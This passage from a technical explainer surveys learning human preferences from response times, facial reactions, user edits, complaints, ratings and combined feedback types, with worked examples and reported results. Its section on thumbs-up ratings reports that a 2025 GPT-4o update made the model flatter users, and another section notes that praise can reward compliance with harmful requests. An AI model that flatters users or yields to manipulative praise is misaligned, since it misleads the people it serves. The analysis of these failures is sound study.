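In *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue for recording how long each decision takes. They give the example of a shopper who skips nearly every product that an online shop recommends. The skips alone don't show which products the shopper almost bought, but a quick skip suggests a clear lack of interest, and a slow one suggests a close decision.

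The *drift-diffusion model*, which comes from psychology, makes this idea precise. It describes a person comparing two options as someone who gathers evidence over time. The running total starts at zero and drifts towards the better option at a speed μ, the difference in reward between the two, with random wobbles on the way. The person picks the first option when the total reaches +1 and the second when it reaches −1. If c is 1 for the first option and −1 for the second, and t is the decision time, then

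average c = tanh(μ)

average t = tanh(μ) / μ

where tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to 1. Dividing the first line by the second leaves μ. The model also predicts that the person picks the first option with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−2μ)), which is the Boltzmann rule with β = 2. So it keeps the usual account of choices and adds a prediction about time.

In the room with the rug, the long route's advantage over the short one is μ = 2w − 2. The table shows the model's predictions, with times in seconds.

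| Rug penalty w | Difference μ | Probability of the long route | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.9997 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 8 | 0.9999999 | 0.125 |

Suppose a person chooses the long route 100 times out of 100. The choices alone show only that w is probably above 1.9. If the person took 0.125 seconds on average, the ratio is 1 / 0.125 = 8, which gives w = 5. Under the model, an estimate from 100 timed choices would usually be within 0.3 of the true value.

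People also differ in how much evidence they want before they decide. If the barriers are at +a and −a, a cautious person has a large a and chooses more slowly but more consistently. The ratio gives μ/a and the choice probabilities give aμ, so multiplying the two gives μ². Response times can therefore help distinguish a strong preference from a cautious chooser, which is impossible from choices alone. For example, a person with μ = 2 and a = 1 and a person with μ = 1 and a = 2 both pick the better option 98 per cent of the time, but the second takes four times as long on average.

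Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still holds. The calculation assumes the random wobbles are the same size for everyone, but someone whose preferences, caution and wobbles were all twice as large would make the same choices at the same speed. Someone who drifts towards the worse option would also look exactly like someone with the opposite rewards.

### Using times when each question comes up once

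Li and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. For each pair of options, they divide the average choice by the average time, then fit the weights to these ratios by linear regression. Their analysis shows why times help most when preferences are strong. With barriers at ±1, the information in a choice is proportional to 1 − tanh²(μ), which falls from 1 to 0.0013 as the strength of preference, μ, rises from 0 to 4. With times included, the figure is at least the average time, which is still 0.25 at μ = 4. A program without times could ask only about close calls, but people take longer over those, and the program doesn't know in advance which they are.

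The researchers tested the method using three datasets of real choices and response times. They fitted a diffusion model to each participant, then simulated that participant answering questions for a fixed total time while the program looked for the best option. The method that used response times made fewer errors than the choice-only methods on all three datasets. However, the simulated participants followed the diffusion model exactly, so the test shows only how much response times help if the model is right.

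Data for training large models usually contain each pair only once, so the observer has no average time to divide by. One solution is to train a network to predict the average time, but its errors carry over into the reward. If the predicted time is 10 per cent too high, the inferred difference is about 9 per cent too low. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, reduce this problem by starting from rough estimates r̃ of the reward difference and t̃ of the average time. They then look for the r that minimises the average of

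(c − (t − t̃)r̃ − r t̃)²

The middle term cancels most of the error. Suppose the true difference is 2, t̃ is 10 per cent too high and r̃ is 10 per cent too low. The formula gives 1.98, compared with 1.82 without the middle term. The remaining error is about 1 per cent, roughly the product of the two 10 per cent errors.

Sawarni and colleagues prove that, for linear rewards, the error of a choice-only estimate grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, but only polynomially if the observer also uses response times in this way. Their method also did best in experiments, including one with images generated from text. An existing scoring model and a simulated diffusion process supplied all the choices and times in that experiment, so it did not measure how long people take to compare images.

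In *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025) estimated the strength of a preference, μ, without having to predict response times. They minimised the average of tμ²/2 − cμ, where t is the response time and c is the choice. This average is smallest when μ equals the average choice divided by the average time. They tested the method on people choosing between earlier and later rewards, fitting the model to 100 of each person's choices and predicting another 40. The average error rate was 6 per cent, lower than that of a model fitted to choices alone. Including response times also made people look more patient. That could matter a great deal for later decisions, since a slightly wrong discount rate can badly distort an inferred reward.

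### Adapting to people the program has never seen

Response times may also help a program predict a new person's choices from a few examples. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, prove that a single layer of linear attention cannot do this correctly for everyone from choices alone. This simple model averages the person's choices, weighted by the features of the options, and multiplies the result by a fixed matrix.

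For example, suppose the two options always differ by 1 on a single feature, and a person gives that feature a weight of θ. In the version of the diffusion model that Sun and colleagues use, the average choice is tanh(θ/2), which is 0.46 for someone with θ = 1 and 0.96 for someone with θ = 4. Multiplying the average choice by 2.16 gives the correct weight for the first person but about 2.1 for the second, whose weight is 4. The average choice divided by the average response time is proportional to θ, so a single multiplier works for both people.

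Sun and colleagues say that adapting from choices is impossible "even with expressive transformer architectures", but their proof covers only the linear model. A model that could invert the tanh curve would recover θ from unlimited choices. Their guarantee for response times also requires many people with the same reward to answer each question, so that the program can average their times.

The table shows how often the trained models predicted choices correctly. In the simulated tests, the "new" people had weights from a different distribution. In the food test, 42 real people chose between pairs of snacks, knowing they would receive one snack at random from the pair they chose. The researchers held out a small group of them as the new people.

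| Test | Familiar people, choices only | Familiar people, with times | New people, choices only | New people, with times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, linear attention | 93.6% | 87.8% | 78.3% | 89.1% |
| Simulated, GPT-2 | 92.5% | 90.5% | 69.4% | 87.5% |
| Food choices, GPT-2, 16 examples | 67.5% | 71.0% | 63.1% | 70.5% |

Response times improved accuracy for new people in every test, but reduced it for familiar people in the simulations. The improvement with real food choices is smaller than in the simulations, but it is better evidence that the method could be useful.

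### What else makes people slow

The diffusion formulas describe only the time a person spends deciding, but people also need time to see or read the options and to press a key. In the rug example, if w = 5 and the person spends an extra 0.3 seconds reading, an observer who ignores this would calculate a ratio of about 2.4 instead of 8 and infer w = 2.2. Li and colleagues found that ignoring the extra time made little difference to their results, but their program only had to find the best option, which it could do even if it underestimated how much better that option was.

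Response times are harder to interpret when people compare text, because long replies take longer to read. An observer who doesn't correct for length would often wrongly conclude that a person had little preference between two long replies. People also work at different speeds, get distracted, and may take longer over a choice because the stakes are high. Echenique and colleagues point out that in hard tasks, wrong answers are often faster than right ones, whereas the basic diffusion model predicts the same average time for both. They show how to extend their method to a model with a randomly varying starting point.

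Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, rely on a much weaker assumption. They assume only that faster choices indicate stronger preferences within a group of similar comparisons, such as those by the same annotator. Their method sorts each group by time and trains the reward network to put the comparisons in the same order. Let s₁ be the predicted difference in reward between the chosen and the rejected option in the faster of two comparisons, and s₂ the same for the slower one. The method then maximises

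exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + 1) × exp(s₂) / (exp(s₂) + 1)

Each 1 in the formula represents an imaginary comparison of strength zero at the bottom of the ranking, which pushes the predicted differences above zero. When a group has only one comparison, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

With simulated response times, the method matched standard training while using 61 to 83 per cent as much data. Kaufmann and colleagues also tried it with real times from MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared replies from language models. The real times did not help, even though the team grouped the comparisons by annotator and text length, possibly because the recorded times included rating several qualities of each reply and justifying the answers. Sorting the comparisons by how much four annotators agreed worked better, raising accuracy on a separate benchmark by 3 percentage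 points. Response times therefore look useful for quick choices between simple options, but none of these studies has shown that they help with real comparisons of long texts.

### Facial reactions

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, tried to learn from facial reactions, such as the wince a person may give before a robot hits something. They recorded the faces of people watching a program perform a task badly, and trained a neural network to predict from the recordings how good or bad each event was. They then used the network's predictions to teach a task.

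The network could infer a ranking of events from recorded faces and use live reactions to improve the program's behaviour. It could also evaluate a robot's movements in a different task. These results show that faces contain some information about rewards, at least when people watch closely and know what the program is supposed to do.

Facial reactions, like the button presses that Knox and Stone studied, come slightly after the event that caused them, so the observer has to work out which event that was. They are also harder to interpret. Pressing a button for "bad" is a deliberate comment on the program, but a person who frowns may be thinking about something else, and some people laugh when a robot drops a plate. A network trained on people watching an assigned task has little opportunity to learn these distinctions.

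### Three ways to read an edit

People often correct a writing assistant's draft before sending it. For example, a user might change "Hey Sam, quick update: the report is late" to "Dear Sam, the report is late". *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to learn from such edits.

The assistant can treat the final text as a demonstration and learn to write it in response to the same request. It can also treat the edit as a comparison, in which the user preferred the final text to the draft. This is a weaker claim because it allows for problems in the final text, where the user may have fixed only the worst ones. Finally, it can treat the amount of editing as a cost. The user replaced one word and deleted two, so the cost is three changes divided by eight words, or about 0.38. This measures how unsatisfactory the draft was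 but doesn't show what would have been better.

To compare these readings, Misra and colleagues need a model of how people edit. Let q(y′ | y) be the probability that the user changes y into y′, and let π\*(y) be the probability that an ideal assistant writes y. They assume that

q(y′ | y) / q(y | y′) = π\*(y′) / π\*(y)

One assumption is that if the ideal assistant is twice as likely to write y′ as y, the user is twice as likely to change y into y′ as the reverse. The comparison between a draft and its edited version then follows the Bradley-Terry model. Another assumption is that, whatever the draft says, the user has a probability of at least γ of turning it into the best possible reply.

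Editing therefore reduces the distance between the assistant's replies and the ideal ones to at most 1 − γ times its original value. A distance of 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1, falls to at most 0.2 when γ is 0.75 and to at most 0.72 when γ is 0.1. An assistant that treats the edited texts as demonstrations learns to copy them, including any faults the user left in, so the guarantee for this method includes an error that does not shrink with more data.

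The comparison reading has no such error. With enough edits, it can produce an assistant arbitrarily close to the ideal one, provided the data cover the possible replies well enough. The cost reading can too, without the assumption about how people edit, but it may need a lot of data if the cost function is complicated or the old drafts rarely resemble good ones.

In this analysis, the ideal assistant keeps the expected amount of editing low without straying too far from the original model. But users don't always care most about how much they have to edit. A wrong figure in an invoice takes one change to correct, but it may matter far more than a greeting that the user rewrites completely.

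Misra and colleagues tested the first two readings on summaries and emails. A language model simulated the user and edited the drafts to fit hidden preferences, such as a preference for bullet points. "Thorough" users corrected everything they disliked, and "partial" users corrected only some of it. The table shows how much editing the trained assistant's drafts needed on average when the user was always thorough. Lower is better.

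| Training | Summaries, thorough users | Summaries, partial users | Emails, thorough users | Emails, partial users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Edits as demonstrations | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Edits as comparisons | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both at once | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

As the theory predicts, demonstrations worked much better for summaries when the users who supplied the edits were thorough. Comparisons did better than demonstrations when users edited only partially, but when users were thorough, comparisons made summaries worse than no training did. Models trained on comparisons also tended to repeat themselves until they reached the length limit. Training on the edits as both demonstrations and comparisons gave by far the best summaries, but for emails it did no better than comparisons alone.

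The researchers did not train an assistant on the cost reading because they found it hard to implement. They did use costs to choose among the trained assistants during the test, and this gave fairly good results in all four settings. They left tests with real people to future work.

### Turning a complaint into a training signal

Chatbot users rarely edit a reply, but they often respond to it. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks whether water is wet and requests a one-word answer, yes or no. The model answers "YES" but adds a full sentence, and the user complains that they asked for only yes or no.

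The model can often correct its mistake once it has read the complaint. Kleine Buening and colleagues use this ability for training. They show the model the original request again, together with the complaint, and calculate how probable each word of its original reply would now be. (Strictly, they do this for tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The training signal for each word is

A = log P(word | request, complaint, earlier words) − log P(word | request, earlier words)

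Suppose the complaint raises the model's probability of "YES" from 0.7 to 0.9 and lowers its probability of continuing with a comma from 0.6 to 0.05. The signals are 0.25 and −2.48. Training makes "YES" slightly more likely and the comma much less likely in reply to similar requests. The method identifies which part of the reply was wrong, even though the user complained only about the reply as a whole.

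This method uses the language model's own understanding of what people mean as its human model. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions, the signal for a whole reply equals the user's reward for it minus a normalising term. This connection to reward inference depends on the model interpreting complaints correctly. For example, it will learn the wrong lesson if it takes a sarcastic "great job" as sincere.

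The researchers trained several models on 14,000 real conversations containing about 50,000 follow-up messages. For Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, the score on a general benchmark of reply quality rose from 49.3 to 51.9 per cent, and the score for following instructions from 83.9 to 85.0 per cent. Scores for maths and coding, creative writing and knowledge also rose slightly. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, improved more in general quality, from 37.9 to 46.1 per cent, but got slightly worse at maths and coding. When the researchers instead trained this smaller model to copy the chatbot replies in the data, its quality score fell to 18.9 per cent, so the improvement did not come from imitating those replies.

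Models also adapted to individual users in separate tests, where language models simulated the users and judged the replies. After 50 interactions with a user who liked short, casual replies, the trained model's replies beat the original model's more than 85 per cent of the time. Real users with less consistent tastes might be harder to learn from.

### How noisy follow-up messages are

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, are less optimistic about the same kind of data. They labelled the user messages in 109 conversations from LMSYS, where people try out and compare chatbots, and WildChat, where people got free access to a chatbot in exchange for sharing their conversations. Feedback appeared in 43 of 74 second messages in LMSYS and 30 of 34 in WildChat. Most of it was negative, such as a correction, a rephrased request or a request for missing information.

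Praise was rare and often misleading. In LMSYS, many of the requests that led to praise were attempts to get the chatbot to do something harmful, and users praised it to encourage it to continue. A program that treats praise as a reward would learn to comply with such requests. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method carries a similar risk because it cannot distinguish a helpful correction from an attempt to manipulate the model.

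Finding feedback automatically is also difficult. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to label whole conversations, it found only 36 per cent of the messages that contained feedback, and 39 per cent of the messages it flagged contained none. Two human annotators agreed with each other reasonably well, so the distinction is fairly clear.

They then tested whether the content of complaints could improve replies. For each complaint, a stronger model wrote one new reply from the original request alone and another that took the complaint into account. For the LMSYS data, a separate reward model rated the reply based on the complaint as better only 19 per cent of the time when it saw just the original request, and 48 per cent of the time, still less than half, when it also saw the complaint. The complaints thus contained information about what users wanted that the reward model could not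 get from the request. Training on the replies based on complaints improved performance on short questions written by researchers, but not on longer and more complex ones.

The two studies may disagree partly because they used different methods. Liu and colleagues trained on whole new replies, while Kleine Buening and colleagues only adjusted the probabilities of words in existing ones. Kleine Buening and colleagues' method also produces little change when a follow-up is unrelated to the reply. If a user asks for an email and then asks what 27 times 4 is, the signals for the words of the email are close to zero.

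The choice of conversations also affected the results. The 14,000 conversations came from a collection that keeps about 3 per cent of WildChat, chosen because they contain signs of feedback. With the same number of randomly selected conversations, Qwen3-8B's quality score rose by 1.4 percentage points instead of 2.6, and its score for maths and coding fell slightly. Both studies measured general performance on benchmarks, which doesn't show whether the people who complained would have been happier with the new model.

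### Thumbs-up buttons and the GPT-4o update

A thumbs-up is easier to process than a complaint, but it gives less information about what the user liked. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also noted that user ratings can favour more agreeable replies.

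OpenAI's usual checks did not stop the release. Its standard evaluations looked good, and users in small-scale trials seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and gave more weight to the positive results. The update combined several changes, so it is unclear how much of the flattery came from the ratings. The episode does show that a trial measuring what users like can miss the same problem as a reward based on their approval.

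A user who asks whether a business plan is sound may give a thumbs-up to "This is brilliant" because they don't yet know that the plan will fail. Annotators who see only part of what happened can make the same kind of mistake, but the user's feedback is even harder to interpret because they also want the plan to be sound.

### Who responds, and what silence means

Ratings also come from a small and unusual group of users. Suppose 1,000 people receive an accurate reply and 70 per cent are satisfied, while another 1,000 receive a flattering reply and 60 per cent are satisfied. In both groups, 3 per cent of the dissatisfied people press thumbs-down. Among the satisfied people, 2 per cent press thumbs-up after the accurate reply, but 5 per cent do after the flattering one because it puts them in a good mood.

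| Reply | Satisfied | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down | Positive share of ratings | No rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 70% | 14 | 9 | 61% | 977 |
| Flattering | 60% | 30 | 12 | 71% | 958 |

The flattering reply gets better ratings although fewer people are satisfied with it.

Most users in this example give no rating, and their silence is almost uninformative. Among the 977 silent people who received the accurate reply, 70 per cent are satisfied, the same as in the whole group. Silence is evidence of satisfaction only when dissatisfied people usually give a rating. If they pressed thumbs-down 90 per cent of the time, the satisfied share of the silent group would rise to 96 per cent.

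The methods in this section treat silence differently. If a user leaves a draft unedited, the cost reading gives it a perfect score, the demonstration reading treats it as the text the user wanted, and the comparison reading provides no information because the original and final texts are identical. But the user may have accepted the draft, given up on it, or pasted it into another program and rewritten it there. Training on follow-up messages leaves out conversations that end after one reply. These made up about 6,000 of the roughly 20,000 conversations in the collection that Kleine Buening and colleagues used, and they could include both users who got what they needed and users who left in frustration. A company could estimate how common each kind is by asking a random sample of silent users, though it would have to interrupt them.

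## Learning from several types of evidence at once, 2018 to 2026

The owner of a household robot might show it a route, push its arm aside, switch it off and rate its work. Each type of evidence leaves gaps that another can fill. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources with different gaps always leaves less ambiguity about the reward function than using either alone.

### Multiplying the evidence

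To combine types, the observer needs a single reward function behind everything the person did, and a human model for each type. If D₁ is the set of demonstrations, D₂ the set of comparisons and so on, Bayes' rule gives

P(R | D₁, D₂, …) ∝ P(R) · P(D₁ | R) · P(D₂ | R) · …

where ∝ means "is proportional to". If a type of evidence is equally probable under every candidate reward, its factor changes nothing.

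The observer can multiply the factors only if the observations are independent given the reward. That is, if the observer already knows R, learning that the person pushed the robot must not change the probability that the person also halts it. Baur and colleagues make this assumption for all their types of feedback.

Suppose a robot crosses a rug, and an observer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its owner minds. An owner who minds reacts on 80 per cent of such trips, and one who doesn't mind reacts on 20 per cent, for other reasons. Anyone who reacts pushes the robot away and then halts it when it returns to its path. The push raises the probability that the owner minds from 0.50 to 0.80. The halt should not change it further, because everyone who pushes also halts. But an observer who treats the two as independent compares 0.8 × 0.8 with 0.2 × 0.2 and raises the probability to 0.94.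 Counting a later complaint in the same way raises it to 0.98, although the owner has objected to only one fault.

Dependence can also make the observer too doubtful. Suppose the push works, so the owner has no reason to halt the robot. An observer who expects halts on 80 per cent of trips if the owner minds and 20 per cent if not, whether or not the owner has pushed, will treat the missing halt as a sign that the owner doesn't mind. The two pieces of evidence then cancel, and the belief returns to 0.50. To avoid both mistakes, the observer has to use the probability of a halt given the push, which someone would have to measure.

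Multiplication also goes wrong if one of the human models is wrong. Suppose the demonstrations suggest a rug penalty of about 0 and the comparisons one of about 5, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. Multiplying the two bell curves gives a narrower one centred on 2.5, so the observer becomes more certain of a value that neither source supports. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, argue that an observer facing such a conflict should spread its belief over a broader range of reward functions. They propose a method for this, based on inverse reward design, and report that it balances caution and informativeness well in a toy environment.

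### Demonstrations first, comparisons afterwards

Early methods used different types of evidence at different stages. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) addresses two weaknesses of learning from comparisons alone. A program that explores at random produces clips that are too similar to reveal much, and comparisons provide only a few hundred bits of information per hour of a person's time. The paper's program therefore begins by imitating an expert's recorded games. It then learns from comparisons of its own clips, much as in the 2017 method. In one version, it also pairs its early clips with clips of the expert and automatically records the expert's as preferred.

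They tested this on nine Atari games, mostly with a simulated judge that compared clips by the game's score. With about 1,000 comparisons, combining demonstrations and comparisons beat pure imitation in seven games. Demonstrations helped most in games where points are hard to find. In two of these, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, comparisons alone led to no progress. In Q\*bert, 1,100 comparisons with demonstrations did better than 6,800 without. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level.

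However, poor demonstrations did harm. The Enduro expert played relatively badly, and adding that expert's games lowered the program's score. In Breakout, the expert never used the strong strategy of tunnelling behind the wall, so the automatic preferences for the expert's clips made the program worse.

Ibarz and colleagues also hired contractors to compare clips. The results were similar to those with the simulated judge in most games, better in Beamrider, and clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. The contractors tended to prefer clips in which the program seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. They meant this as encouragement, but the resulting reward trapped the program in repetitive behaviour.

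In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) use demonstrations to set the robot's initial belief about the reward. The robot then refines that belief by asking the person to compare trajectories. In their experiments, β was 0.02 for demonstrations and 1 for answers, so the robot treated demonstrations as much less reliable. They assume that a person gives each demonstration without considering the previous ones, and that each answer depends only on the current question and the reward.

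They argue that giving the robot a demonstration before it asks questions yields at least as much information as the reverse order. A demonstration is equally informative whenever it arrives, because the robot doesn't influence it, but the robot can ask better questions once it has seen one. This argument is sound for a single question but not necessarily for a series, because the robot chooses each question without looking ahead, and choosing the best next question at every step doesn't always produce the best series.

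The robot chooses questions whose answers it can't predict but the person can give confidently. An older method chose questions based only on the robot's uncertainty, and Bıyık and colleagues prove that under this method, comparing a path with itself is an ideal question. Their robot also stops asking when the expected information is no longer worth the person's time.

In simulations, one demonstration followed by ten comparisons worked as well as 30 comparisons alone in a driving task, 35 in Lunar Lander and 20 with a robot arm. The arm is hard to steer well, and three demonstrations with it gave worse results than one. Bıyık and colleagues explain that several poor demonstrations make the robot more confident in the wrong reward.

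Fifteen people then trained a real robot arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding an obstacle. Each used two systems, one that learned from five demonstrations and one that learned from a single demonstration and 15 comparisons. They judged that the combined system did the task better and preferred it for future use, and both differences were statistically significant. The system that learned only from demonstrations often gave too much weight to avoiding the obstacle. In a test where the obstacle was closer to the robot than in training, it sometimes didn't try to reach the goal.

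People didn't find the combined system significantly easier to use, partly because the robot took about 45 seconds to prepare each question. The study also had no group that used only comparisons, so it shows that comparisons improved on demonstrations but not how much the single demonstration contributed.

### One reward model for several types

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes three ways to use several types of evidence. A designer can convert them into one form before learning, treat them all as signs of the same underlying reward, or use them for different purposes, such as one type for the goal and another for safety limits.

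Mehta and Losey, in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), train one reward model on all three types of evidence in the title. They assume that whatever the person does is an intentional improvement to the robot's behaviour. The program slightly deforms the trajectory that the person demonstrated, corrected or preferred, and trains the model to score the person's version above the deformed ones. For example, if someone guides a mug past a laptop at a distance of 30 cm, the program might create versions at 25 and 35 cm and learn that both are worse. The robot then searches for the highest-scoring trajectory within its physical limits. People can give whichever type of input they like, and the robot can also ask for it.

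This approach works only for feedback that identifies a better trajectory, which a rating of two stars out of five doesn't do. Baur and colleagues also object that the designer still decides how much each type of feedback counts, for instance by choosing how often the program samples it during training.

### Six simulated types in ten environments

To compare more types, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, simulated six of them:

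- ratings of a trajectory segment from 1 to 10
- comparisons of two segments
- demonstrations by a trained expert program
- corrections, in which the expert program improves on a given segment
- descriptions, which give a score to a group of similar states and actions
- descriptive preferences, which compare two such groups

They used ten environments: six simulated walking or swimming robots, a robot arm and three driving tasks. For each type of evidence, they trained a reward network on 10,000 segments of up to 50 steps, or on 10,000 groups, and then trained a policy on the learned reward.

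Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally worked best, although demonstrations were best for the swimming robot. Comparisons are the usual choice, but other types of evidence often matched or beat them. But the descriptions had an advantage that people could hardly reproduce, because each one gave the average true reward of a small group of states and actions, and 10,000 of them together described the true reward in detail. Descriptions also worked well when Metz and colleagues added noise.

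On the four-legged Ant, the learned reward correlated strongly with the true one, but the policy was poor. On the Humanoid, policies performed nearly as well as the expert, even though the learned rewards were much less accurate. A policy's score alone is therefore weak evidence that a method has found what the person wants.

Metz and colleagues combined the types of evidence by averaging the predictions of the six reward networks, either equally or with more weight on predictions that seemed more certain. The average matched the best single type on HalfCheetah, but on Walker2d it did no better than a typical single type, and sometimes did worse.

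Averaging can fail because a network still contributes a prediction about things absent from its training data. Suppose comparisons have shown that stepping in wet paint has a reward of −12, and the demonstrations took place in rooms without paint, so the demonstration network predicts 0. The average is −6. If the way around the paint takes eight extra steps, each with a reward of −1, a robot following the average will walk through the paint, though the detour is better by 4. If the observer multiplies probabilities instead, the demonstrations have no effect on the estimate for paint. The networks may also use different scales, and then the one with the largest numbers dominates the average.

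### A shared reward with separate likelihoods

Baur and colleagues designed MAVRL to multiply the probabilities in problems too large for exact calculation to be practical. A neural network called the *reward encoder* takes a state and an action and outputs the mean and variance of a bell curve for the reward. Every type of feedback trains this same network. A second network estimates Q(s, a), the expected return of an action followed by optimal behaviour, so the program doesn't have to solve a planning problem for every candidate reward.

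Each type has its own likelihood. Comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model, demonstrations follow the Boltzmann rule for each action, and stops follow the hazard model described earlier. For ratings, the program learns a set of cutpoints ψ that divide the possible returns into categories. The probability of rating k for a trajectory with return G is

P(k | G) = F(ψₖ − G) − F(ψₖ₋₁ − G)

where F(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). The lowest cutpoint is minus infinity and the highest is plus infinity. With three possible ratings and cutpoints at 0 and 4 between them, a trajectory with a return of 2 gets the middle rating with probability 0.76, and one with a return of 6 gets the top rating with probability 0.88. The cutpoints don't have to be evenly spaced, so a person may be quick to give four stars but slow to give five.

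At each training step, the program samples rewards from the encoder's curves, calculates how probable all the feedback would be under them, and adjusts the networks to increase

Σ E[log P(Dₘ | R)] − λ_KL · KL + λ_TD · consistency

The sum runs over the types of feedback, and E averages over the sampled rewards. The KL term keeps the curves close to a prior centred on zero. The last term favours agreement between the two networks, meaning that R(s, a) is close to Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′) for each observed step.

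Baur and colleagues say that this removes the need to decide by hand how much each type of evidence should count, but it does so only partly. The designer still has to set β and the other numbers that describe how reliable people are, or infer them under further assumptions. Demonstrations and stops also depend only on the Q network, so they affect the reward only through the last term, and λ_TD helps determine how much they count. Baur and colleagues report that performance is stable across a broad range of values for both λs.

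They tested the method on three small grid worlds and three standard control tasks. The table shows the return of a policy trained on the inferred reward, averaged over ten runs. A score of 100 matches a policy trained on the true reward, and 0 matches random behaviour.

| Task | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Ratings | Stops | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 59.2 | 80.4 | 41.1 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
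| Grid with sparse rewards | 80.0 | 95.0 | 58.8 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
| Grid with traps | 78.3 | 46.5 | 60.4 | 46.1 | 95.3 |
| Acrobot | 74.4 | 99.7 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 97.9 |
| CartPole | 92.2 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 96.5 | 100.0 |
| Lunar Lander | 47.5 | 115.7 | 56.6 | 69.3 | 93.5 |

In a summary for general readers, Baur and colleagues write that combining types of evidence "reliably beat using any single type alone". The combination did so on the grids, but it only tied with ratings alone on CartPole and did worse than demonstrations alone on Acrobot and Lunar Lander.

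Joint learning beat averaging separately trained reward models. The averaged models scored 54.9 on the cliff grid, 94.1 on the sparse grid, 47.3 on the trap grid and 59.9 on Lunar Lander, all below the figures in the last column. On the grids, MAVRL performed about as well as, or better than, a method that samples from the exact probabilities, and it learned a reward in about 5 seconds, compared with about 155 seconds for that method.

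Good policies again did not require an accurate reward. Baur and colleagues measured the distance between the inferred and true rewards on the grids, ignoring potential shaping, scale and added constants. A distance of 0 means the rewards are equivalent, 1 means they are opposite, and two unrelated rewards are about 0.71 apart. With all four types of evidence, the distances were between 0.38 and 0.52, even though the policies scored 95 or more. The inferred rewards were still useful when conditions changed. When Baur and colleagues made the robot's actions less predictable on the cliff and trap grids and trained new policies on the rewards they had already inferred, performance fell more slowly with all four types than with one. In Lunar Lander with stronger gravity and wind, the rewards from all four types and from demonstrations alone both still worked well.

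### The same amount of feedback

In the table above, the combination used all the feedback that the single types used separately. To test whether variety itself helps, Baur and colleagues ran a second experiment in which every combination had the same total amount of feedback, 256 pieces for Lunar Lander and 64 for each of the other tasks. They used a search program to divide the feedback among the types.

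| Task | Best single type | Best pair | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 61.6 (ratings) | 99.1 (demonstrations and ratings) | 61.9 |
| Grid with sparse rewards | 70.0 (comparisons) | 88.2 (demonstrations and ratings) | 52.9 |
| Grid with traps | 74.5 (comparisons) | 75.5 (comparisons and ratings) | 46.3 |
| Acrobot | 99.8 (ratings or stops) | 99.8 (demonstrations and stops) | 99.8 |
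| CartPole | 100.0 (any) | 100.0 (five of the six pairs) | 100.0 |
| Lunar Lander | 115.7 (demonstrations) | 101.4 (demonstrations and ratings) | 112.4 |

On the sparse and trap grids, one well-chosen type of evidence beat the mixture of four, and on the cliff grid they tied. Some of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs, but the one on the trap grid is not. A good pair of types did at least as well as the best single type in every environment except Lunar Lander. With all four types available, the search could have given nearly the whole budget to the best pair, so the full mixture probably scored low partly because the search divided the budget poorly, as well as because of the mixture itself.

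The search also scored each division by the policy's true return, which a designer who needs to infer the reward cannot see. It counted one demonstration as equal to one rating, although a demonstration usually takes a person much longer to provide.

### Unreliable feedback

Baur and colleagues also tested the program with simulated people who were much less reliable than it assumed. They generated demonstrations with a β of 0.1 while the program assumed 10, and comparisons with a β of 0.01 while it assumed 5. They also added noise to the ratings and made the simulated people much slower to stop the robot than the program assumed. The table shows the scores when the program learned from all four types of evidence.

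| Unreliable type | Grid with a cliff | Grid with sparse rewards | Grid with traps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 100.0 | 95.3 |
| Comparisons | 90.3 | 90.0 | 91.9 |
| Ratings | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Stops | 100.0 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
| Demonstrations | 38.1 | 50.0 | 73.0 |
| All four | 43.2 | 50.0 | 53.8 |

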